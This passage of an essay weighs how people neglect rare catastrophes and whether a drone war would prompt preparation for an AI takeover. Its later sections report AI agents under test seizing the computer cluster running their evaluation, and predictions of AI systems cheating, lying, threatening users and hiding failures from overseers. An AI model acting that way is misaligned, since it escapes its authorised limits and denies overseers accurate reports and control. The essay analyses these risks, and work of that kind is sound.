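Chains have their own biases. People who can't picture a step clearly tend to assign it a probability near 50 percent, so the result depends on the number of steps. Three steps at 60 percent each give 22 percent, while six give less than 5 percent. A chain also leaves out any route to disaster that its author didn't think of, and its steps can affect one another. For instance, if drones make leaders more willing to fight, they raise the first probability as well as the second.

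A chain of probabilities is still a useful check on the other methods. The power law fitted to past wars gave a chance of about 8 percent that some war will kill at least 300 million people by 2100, assuming one civilian dies for each soldier. A war that large would almost certainly involve great powers. If the chance of a great-power war is 40 percent, about one such war in five would have to kill at least 300 million people, with or without drones, to match the power law's estimate. Anyone who finds that share too high has to believe either that a great-power war is likelier than 40 percent or that the probability of the largest wars falls faster than the power law predicts.

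## Do people give too little weight to the largest catastrophes?

Human extinction would kill about 28 times as many people as the imagined drone war, which kills 300 million. It would also prevent every later generation from existing, and philosophers disagree about how much worse that makes it. Experiments suggest that many people don't even weigh large death tolls in proportion to their size, and that their answers change a great deal with the wording of the question.

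### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit expected most people to say that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of the world's population is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. He thought the second difference was very much greater.

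He reasoned that the surviving 1 percent, about 83 million people today, could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole period were a single day, history so far would take up less than half a second. Killing the last 1 percent would also prevent all the human history that could follow.

Parfit thought that people with very different values should agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all future happiness. Other people care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, but the highest achievements in these would probably also lie in the future. Matthew Rendall, a political theorist, quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be about a million times worse than killing 99 percent of people.

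The opposing view is that extinction would be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but that people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, extinction in Parfit's comparison adds 83 million deaths to a toll of 8.2 billion, so it is only about 1 percent worse. This fits the common belief that failing to have a child is nothing like killing one. The view makes it harder to explain why it would be so bad if everyone alive painlessly became infertile.

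Our choices affect which people will be born, so a policy that causes a disaster centuries from now may harm nobody who would have existed without it. Parfit was sure that such a policy could still be wrong, but admitted that he hadn't found the principle that explains why. His comparison depends on the survivors recovering and on their descendants having lives worth living. If the 83 million survivors could never rebuild civilisation, the war that killed 99 percent would be nearly as bad as extinction by his own standards.

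On either view, extinction would be at least 28 times as bad as the imagined drone war, so someone who sees little difference between 300 million and 8.3 billion deaths is making a mistake.

### What the public says

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, which makes recovery more plausible than in Parfit's version. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Among British participants who got the basic version, 83 percent ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Participants who gave this ranking then said which difference was greater.

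Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of participants who thought the difference between a catastrophe affecting 80 percent and one affecting all was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one affecting 80 percent.

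| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. In the first three groups, all the differences from the basic version were too large to be likely by chance, except the American result for sterility.

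People who chose the first 80 percent weren't necessarily mistaken. If only deaths matter, killing 80 percent is four times as bad as killing the remaining 20 percent. But a short reminder doubled the share of both British and American participants who agreed with Parfit, which suggests that many of those who disagreed without it had overlooked future generations rather than considered and dismissed them. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him.

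But the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The description of a perfect future also changed the scenario, and participants could reasonably think that losing a perfect world is worse than losing one like ours. The rise to 77 percent therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the public would agree with Parfit on reflection.

### Ten times the victims, the same concern

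Psychologists use the term scope insensitivity for concern that grows far more slowly than the number of victims. In the best-known example, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) asked people how much they would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that the ponds killed 2,000 birds a year, another heard 20,000 and a third heard 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

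Officials use surveys of this kind to put a monetary value on damage to nature, as the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains, so their reliability matters in court. Exxon was facing lawsuits over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, which gave it an interest in discrediting the method, and it held the copyright on the bird report. The questionnaire also told people that even the largest number was only about 2 percent of the bird population, which may have made all three losses seem small. In other surveys, people have offered more money to protect more, though the increase was often much less than proportional.

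The same pattern appears in judgements of human deaths. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, describe an earlier experiment in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. Their judgements roughly followed the formula

perceived size = k × deaths^0.32

where k is a constant. Doubling the deaths made a war seem only 25 percent larger. The paper says that a war with nine times the deaths seemed about three times as large, but an exponent of 0.32 gives only about twice as large. If the formula held for far larger tolls, which nobody has tested, extinction would seem less than three times as large as the imagined drone war. Stating the same losses as deaths per day raised the exponent to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional. This kind of numbing therefore depends heavily on how the numbers are presented.

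Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then tested how people value saving lives. In their first study, 54 economics students compared ways for a small country to spend money. Two programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Each student compared both programmes with spending on roads and jobs. On a scale from −6 to +6, their average preference was 0.45 for the small-camp programme and −0.20 for the large-camp one. When asked directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent preferred the large camp.

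The second study described a plane that could purify enough water to keep 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would raise the share of sick people with clean water by 45 percentage points in a small camp and by 2 in a large one. The 162 students rated the plane more beneficial in the small camps, although it would save the same number of people in either size of camp.

In the third study, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 for one that threatened 290,000. By these medians, a treatment that saved 10,000 people would deserve the grant if it treated the rarer disease but not if it treated the more common one.

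These results haven't all held up. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the work in *Numbing or sensitization*, and FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, part of a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Three attempts to repeat the refugee-camp comparison found the opposite, with people valuing the lives more when the camp was large. The original result came from only 54 students, so it should carry little weight. Even if it were reliable, it would show that people prefer to solve most of a small problem, not that they care too little about a large one.

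Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the original experiments, argues more broadly in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) that statistics about mass murder don't stir the emotions that lead people to act, however large the numbers. Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist whom Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues quote, said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but could discuss the destruction of whole cities with detachment, because he couldn't multiply one person's pain by the number of dead.

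Psychologists disagree about the cause. People's capacity for feeling might run out, or they might hold back compassion because they expect that helping so many would demand too much of them. Slovic concludes that societies can't rely on feelings and need laws and institutions that respond to mass killing. He admits that the Genocide Convention of 1948, which should have done this, hasn't worked well.

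### Judging risks by what comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a chapter on biases and global risks, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example that most people guess more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. More words actually have R as their third letter, but people guess wrong because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

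The same habit distorts estimates of risk. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. Newspapers report murders and accidents far more often than deaths from disease, and people tended to overestimate the causes of death that got more coverage.

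Disasters that have never happened get no news coverage. People who live on flood plains often fail to buy flood insurance, and tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. People who thought about war the same way would treat the Second World War as the upper limit. A power law fitted to past wars allows for larger ones, but nobody has memories of a war larger than that.

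Films and news can make a rare disaster vivid before it happens, so availability doesn't always lead people to neglect it. The 1978 study found that people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Extinction is the rarest cause of all, but whether people overestimate or underestimate its likelihood probably depends more on the stories they have heard than on how rare it is.

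### Can people worry about two things at once?

People might also neglect a catastrophe because they are already worried about something else. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one threat leaves less for others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a large test of this idea, because a frightening new threat arrived within weeks while climate change remained as serious as before.

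Attention to climate change fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires, and then fell again.

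British people's worry about climate change barely changed in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three showed no significant change. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 percent still considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British Twitter posts that mentioned climate fell by more than half.

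Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that attention may be limited but that there is little evidence of a limit on worry.

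Lost attention could still matter. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth preventing. Governments also have limited time, and a minister who still worries about a threat but never discusses it won't do much about it.

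War, like the pandemic, may not exhaust people's worry about other dangers. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) draws on a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion. About half said that the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56 percent were highly concerned about climate change, compared with 44 percent of those whose lives the war had affected least. After adjustment for age, sex and region, people whose lives had changed completely had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low concern.

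This survey of people living through the war with the most drone use is evidence against the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, but it is only one survey. Anxious people may report both a greater effect from the war and more concern about the climate, and the researchers had no answers from before the invasion to compare. They also asked how worried people were about experiencing bad weather themselves within three years, which is a much nearer and more personal threat than the possible end of humanity.

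Other evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, and another in which the war did not change Germans' willingness to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites work showing that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts. Climate change is also an unusually familiar threat, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a permanent concern in Britain. A newer or less familiar risk might lose support more easily.

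### The tragedy of the uncommons

The institutions that handle ordinary dangers are also poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke University, used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" in a review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner. The phrase plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains from using more of it. Societies often prevent this. When fish become scarce, prices rise and catches shrink, which gives governments or fishing communities time to set limits. A rare catastrophe may come without such warning, and nobody may be left to learn from it.

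Wiener later developed the idea in a lecture summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. He gave three causes of neglect: people can't recall an example, huge numbers of victims numb them, and the law fails to deter those who create the risk. He also argued that the best reason to act in advance is that we can't learn from experience, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason because we can often resolve it by waiting.

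The threat of lawsuits fails as a deterrent because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But victims could recover at most $1 billion, so the company's expected cost is only $1 million a year, a thousandth of the expected damage. If the damage included everyone's death, nobody would be left to sue. Lipsitch and colleagues (2016) add that companies and governments can gain from treating unpredictable risks as less likely than they are, and call the resulting lack of protection a market failure.

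Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, propose a partial remedy. A company would have to hold substantial funds before starting a dangerous activity, pay for all the damage it caused, and pay a tax on the expected damage beyond what it could afford. In the example, the tax would be about $999 million a year. To set the tax, however, somebody has to estimate the probability of the damage. The scheme also does little about wars, because governments start them and no court could collect from a government that had killed hundreds of millions of people.

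Expert warnings may not lead people to give these catastrophes more weight. In *Cassandra's Curse*, Colo (2022) analyses a mathematical model in which several parties contribute to a shared harm and an expert who wants the best for everyone advises them on how bad it will be. Each party cares mainly about its own share of the damage, so the expert has a reason to exaggerate. The parties know this, and they ignore the advice when there are many of them or the damage is fairly mild. Few governments could fight a war on the largest scale, so warnings about one might work better than warnings about emissions, which come from almost 200 countries.

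Wiener expected experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes. Recent surveys support only part of this. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) that the median American put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. A group of 80 experts had given a median of 6 percent. The public therefore considers extinction about as likely as experts do, or more so, but gives it a fairly low priority. When Americans ranked eight societal problems to address, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

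### Good reasons to worry less

People can rank a distant catastrophe low without being biased, because it may deserve less effort than its size suggests, most simply because it is unlikely. For someone who counts only deaths, extinction and the imagined drone war, with its 300 million deaths, deserve equal attention if extinction is 28 times less likely. Under the power law fitted to past wars, extinction is only about seven times less likely, so it would account for more of the expected deaths. But if the probability of very large wars falls faster than that, by more than half with each doubling of the death toll, the drone war would account for more.

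Catastrophes are harder to weigh when nobody can estimate their probability. Wiener points out that the lower the probability people consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine. If losing humanity counted as an infinite loss, every one of these would have an infinite expected loss, and there would be no way to choose between them. Posner avoids this by giving extinction a dollar value. He multiplied 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, by $50,000 each and got $600 trillion. By that measure, removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk would be worth $600 million a year. The US government then used a value of $7 million a life to assess health rules. At that value, the 6 billion people alive at the time would alone have been worth 70 times Posner's total.

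Precautions against one catastrophe can also cause another. Wiener gives the example of trying to deflect an asteroid and breaking it into many pieces that hit the Earth. A government that automated its nuclear launches for fear of a sudden drone attack would run a similar risk.

People may also believe that they personally can do little. Coleman and colleagues found that 92 percent of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated governments' ability to make a meaningful difference at 5.8 on average, and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. Someone with a job and a sick parent can therefore reasonably give extinction very little thought and still want the government to work on it. Even a government might prefer a vaccine programme that is certain to save 100,000 people to a policy meant to cut the chance of extinction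 by 0.01 percentage points. Such a cut would save 830,000 people on average, but nobody could check whether the policy had achieved it.

Discounting is more controversial. Many economists give future benefits and harms a little less weight for each year of delay. Parfit objected that at 5 percent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he considered outrageous. The correct figure is about 285 million, but the error hardly weakens his objection.

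Parfit accepted several reasons for giving future harms less weight but denied that time itself was one of them. Predictions about the distant future are more often wrong, later generations may be richer, and no generation has to make unlimited sacrifices for the next. He thought we should apply each reason where it holds. A fixed yearly discount rate would give less weight to a death in 400 years even if we were certain it would happen.

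Discounting future deaths can't explain why people neglect a catastrophe that might come soon. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a death ten years from now counts 61 percent as much as a death today. But the same rate leaves little of Parfit's case for treating extinction as uniquely bad, because it makes an endless future worth only about 20 times as much as a single year. Uncertainty about survival can also greatly reduce the expected value of the future, even without discounting for time. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, it could expect to last about 1,000 more years, so preventing one catastrophe would save far less than a billion years of history.

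Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that these reasons don't fully explain people's priorities. Participants said how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. A 30 percent chance that everyone dies means about 2.5 billion expected deaths, within the lifetimes of many people alive today. The question supplied the probability, and discounting has little effect over so short a time. Doubts about what governments can achieve, or a belief that people suffering now come first, might justify such high thresholds.

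Some of the answers also contradicted each other. In the first American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. But 71 percent said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate for that to be so. At least a third of the participants must have given both answers.

The researchers then tried to change people's minds. In one experiment, some of the 1,000 American participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, which suggests that people hadn't fully taken in the difference in scale. Yet they gave no more resources to preventing extinction, rather than to problems such as healthcare, than the other participants did. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply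 the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people without the training.

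## Would a drone war lead societies to prepare for a larger AI catastrophe, or to neglect it?

A war that killed 300 million people might change priorities that a 15-minute lesson on probability did not. Survivors would have seen what happens when armies let software choose targets, and they might limit AI before it caused something worse. They might also conclude that they had suffered because the enemy's AI was better than theirs. After a war between great powers, they would probably choose to build better AI over limiting it, unless machines had clearly attacked the people who launched them.

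### Losing control to AI

In the larger catastrophe, humanity loses control to AI systems and possibly goes extinct. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, described it in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. Even if nobody died, he says, humans would no longer govern themselves.

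"Loss of control" can also mean something much smaller. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses the term for models that break their authorised limits so badly that a human operator can no longer prevent the harm. That could happen at one company without endangering humanity. In the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano argues that the hack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

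Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Christiano (2026) gave his own in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes one from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several more, most of them undated.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
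|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% if developers go as fast as they can | AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "a not unreasonable estimate" | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
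| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", which can mean extinction or less |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom" |

Christiano's two estimates are consistent because the coin flip applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest route. In November he still called the risk within three years "high" after allowing for realistic policies, but gave no number. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he also told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government. That estimate is about what AI could do, and a system with that power might never use it.

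None of these figures is based on a model or a record of similar events. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess". But even rough guesses matter when so many people could die. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, a figure invented for illustration, then a 15 percent chance of one would mean an average of about 620 million deaths. That is twice the toll of the imagined drone war, even if that war were certain. If Christiano's estimate is ten times too high, the average is 62 million, about the same as for a one in five chance of the drone war.

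Most Americans are worried too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

But few people treat the risk as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June survey of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, hardly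 more than the 6 percent of all voters who did. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing in the danger seems to have made very little difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

### Would the war come in time?

Campaigners for a halt to AI development, who doubt that any disaster will prompt societies to act, have listed the conditions for a useful warning shot. It must be likely to happen, and to happen while there is still time to act. It must be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People must blame AI for it, whether or not AI was responsible, and turn against further AI development as a result. A workable policy must also be ready.

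On Christiano's timetable, a drone war of the imagined size would probably come too late to prompt preparation for an AI takeover. In the worked example of the four-stage war, each power built drones for five years, so even if that war began tomorrow, a takeover could happen before its deadliest stages. A short clash between autonomous patrols could come soon enough, but it might kill only a few people and make little impression. Someone who expects dangerous AI to take 30 years has much less reason to worry about timing.

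The war could also give societies more time to prepare, even if it persuaded nobody of the danger. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and a war that destroyed its factories would slow AI development for years. But governments at war might give AI companies whatever electricity and chips were left.

The war would certainly affect people, but they might draw the wrong lesson from it. In the worked example, most deaths come from hunger and disease, so many survivors would never have seen an armed drone and might remember the war mainly as a famine.

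### Getting used to it

A sudden event gives people an occasion to change their minds, but autonomous warfare has so far come gradually, and each new step has stayed in the news for only a few days. When drones dropped tear gas on protesters in Gaza in 2018 and in India in 2024, the outrage stayed local and no lasting restrictions followed.

In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, gives a good example of how this happens. He doubts that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July was a breakthrough, because a person had chosen the petrol station and Israeli and American weapons have long been able to find certain targets on their own. He thinks the news was that civilians had died and that the Russians had used a widely available chip. Sparrow is right about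 the history and is still alarmed, but at every future step somebody will be able to point to an older weapon that did nearly the same thing.

People would have plenty of time to get used to the four-stage war, because software takes over the choice of targets gradually and the rules on attacking cities loosen a little at a time. A flash war would be far more sudden, and so would the first use of armed robots against a crowd in a rich democracy. Such an attack might shock people there more than a much deadlier one abroad.

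Decades of films about killer robots also make such weapons less surprising, but 300 million deaths would still shock people because no war has killed that many. Whether the war changed their views on AI would depend on whom they blamed for it.

### The enemy, the manufacturer or AI?

Governments order most of the killing in a drone war, and victims would blame them first, then generals and drone manufacturers. The companies building the most capable AI might escape blame entirely, especially if the drones ran small, specialised programs that those companies hadn't written.

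Americans already worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent in a Quinnipiac poll) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 percent). A war in which governments used drones to kill civilians would seem to prove the larger group right. The natural remedy would then be to restrict who can use AI, which would not protect anyone from an AI that nobody controls.

Even people who blamed the software might ask for better software. The four-stage war starts when a program mistakes warning shots for an attack, and engineers could say, perhaps correctly, that a more intelligent program would have distinguished the two. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book that calls for a halt to AI development, predicts a similar argument after an AI-assisted terrorist attack. AI companies might say that the terrorist tricked the model because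 it wasn't clever enough to notice, and that the solution is a cleverer model.

The supplement also argues, more basically, that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't fail clumsily and leave people time to shut it down. Any AI disaster that humanity survives will therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and people may not see its relevance to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Drones fit this description well, because software that can recognise a vehicle but can't plan provides little evidence about whether a superintelligent system would obey.

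Assigning blame also requires evidence, which wars destroy. Of millions of strikes, few would get as thorough an investigation as the one in Zaporizhzhia. Each government would also have reasons to say that the enemy's machines had acted on orders and that its own had acted by mistake.

### Against AI, or for more of it?

The campaigners who drew up the conditions are especially doubtful that military AI would turn people against AI development. The spread of armed robots is one of two kinds of event they discuss that bear on a drone war. They accept that footage of a robot confronting a person would be powerful, but expect people to be angry at the robots' makers and users. Ukraine presents its ground robots as machines that are destroyed so that soldiers aren't killed, and its General Staff credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent. People who believed this would want robots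 for their own army.

The other event is a sudden improvement in drone software, perhaps because advanced AI wrote it. A demonstration in which one drone defeated ten good older ones could alarm defence officials, even if the public never heard of it. The campaigners think the officials would probably respond by spending more on AI. Any government that wanted restraint would most likely be one that knew it had fallen behind.

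Opinion polls give some reason to expect more opposition than this. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while 36 percent supported it (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The survey followed reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran. But those operations were far from the respondents, and support could rise quickly if an enemy's drones were attacking American cities.

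The race for AI already blocks limits on it in peacetime. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence in September, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. In a Politico survey reported in the same article, 48 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. During a war with China, many of the people who now support a pause would see it as surrender.

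### Governments with too much else to do

A government that had lost millions of citizens would have to feed the survivors and restore power before it dealt with a future danger. Its experts might be dead or working on weapons. Officials might stay worried about AI, as people stayed worried about the climate during the COVID-19 pandemic, but give it much less attention.

International cooperation would suffer most. Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, and a war between the United States and China would leave the two leading AI powers with very little trust in each other. War might still make it easier for AI companies to slow down at a critical moment. Christiano told Patel that they would find this hard because thieves could steal their models or methods, and a wartime government would probably guard these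 much more closely. But secrecy would also make it harder for each country to check whether the other had stopped.

Exhaustion doesn't always prevent reform. Allied governments designed the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1944 and 1945, while they were still fighting. They could do so because officials had already spent years on the plans and the winners largely agreed on what had gone wrong.

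After a drone war, the most complete plan available might be the rules on autonomous weapons that experts are now drafting in Geneva. Governments could adopt them quickly and feel that they had dealt with the cause of the disaster, even though the rules wouldn't limit the development of general AI. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show how much existing plans matter. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. By the same logic, a drone war could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted one.

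### The case that societies would learn

People who expect societies to respond have several arguments, and events in 2026 support some of them. The first is that failures short of catastrophe are now common. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from before the Hugging Face hack, gives three reasons why they might be. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals may act before it is ready. AI is also much better at some tasks than at others, so a system could overestimate its abilities and fail in public. And if AI improves slowly or stalls, there is more time for such failures to happen before a catastrophic one.

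The essay argues that a visible failure makes a different kind of politics possible, because governments are bad at acting on theoretical dangers but are used to responding to accidents. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that he would support much stronger measures if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, he wrote in favour of slowing down. The Blaze reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed a slower pace.

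Years ago, Christiano expected warnings of this kind. He predicted that AI systems would fail on a large scale in ways that looked like malice, and then cover up the failures. He expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users, and AI soldiers to desert, after which most people would recognise a serious problem. He thought it fairly unlikely, perhaps 10 to 20 percent, that people would see nothing alarming except a failed takeover because all AI systems shared the aim of taking over.

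This prediction has held up quite well, since AI agents have cheated, lied and broken into computers. But Christiano also expected developers to fix the obvious failures until the only ones left were hidden and slow to emerge. He now says that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. Visible failures could therefore stop because AI had become safe or because it had become better at hiding them, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

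A drone war could teach societies the most about a larger AI catastrophe if the drones disobeyed their own side. If thousands of them ignored an order to stop, or attacked the army that had launched them, nobody could blame the enemy for their disobedience. Even if such a failure killed only a few thousand people, it would resemble an AI takeover far more closely than a war in which every drone did what its commanders wanted.

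Another argument is that leaders don't need a disaster to make them act. Politicians could wait for accidents in mines or aircraft because other people were in them, but an AI catastrophe would threaten the politicians too. Nuclear weapons show that governments can recognize such a danger in advance. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that a new kind of bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee within months, almost six years before the first nuclear explosion. After the war, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons, which both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted.

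The precedent is good evidence that governments can act on a theory, but how they acted is much less reassuring. Roosevelt's government responded to the danger by building the bomb, because it feared that Germany would build one first. The talks on abolishing nuclear weapons failed because the Americans wanted inspections before they gave up their weapons and the Soviets wanted the weapons gone first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

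The public response to the events of 2026 was also weaker than it first appears, with no general turn against AI. In July, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the Hugging Face hack would finally lead to regulation. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the hack and weeks of warnings about extinction, 53 percent did. Because the question is about daily life, people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

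Experts may react to quite different events than the public does. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano as saying that for many people, the surge of AI results in mathematics in October was "an extremely alarming warning shot". AI research resembles mathematics in some ways, so AI might soon improve itself just as quickly. The surge harmed nobody, and it probably looked like good news to most other people.

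### Influenza, COVID-19 and two world wars

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is the clearest case of a war overlapping with a deadlier disaster. By common estimates, the First World War killed 15 to 20 million people and influenza killed about 50 million, though published figures for influenza range from 17 to 100 million. Governments at war censored news of the disease, which became known as the "Spanish flu" because neutral Spain did not censor it. The war then dominated public memory for decades.

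This shows that people can give far more attention to a war than to something that killed more of them, but not that the war caused the neglect. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more and also faded quickly from memory, with no world war to compete with them. An organisation with a direct interest can prepare even when the public has forgotten. The US Army had lost tens of thousands of soldiers to the 1918 influenza, and when another world war approached, it set up a research programme that produced a vaccine by 1945.

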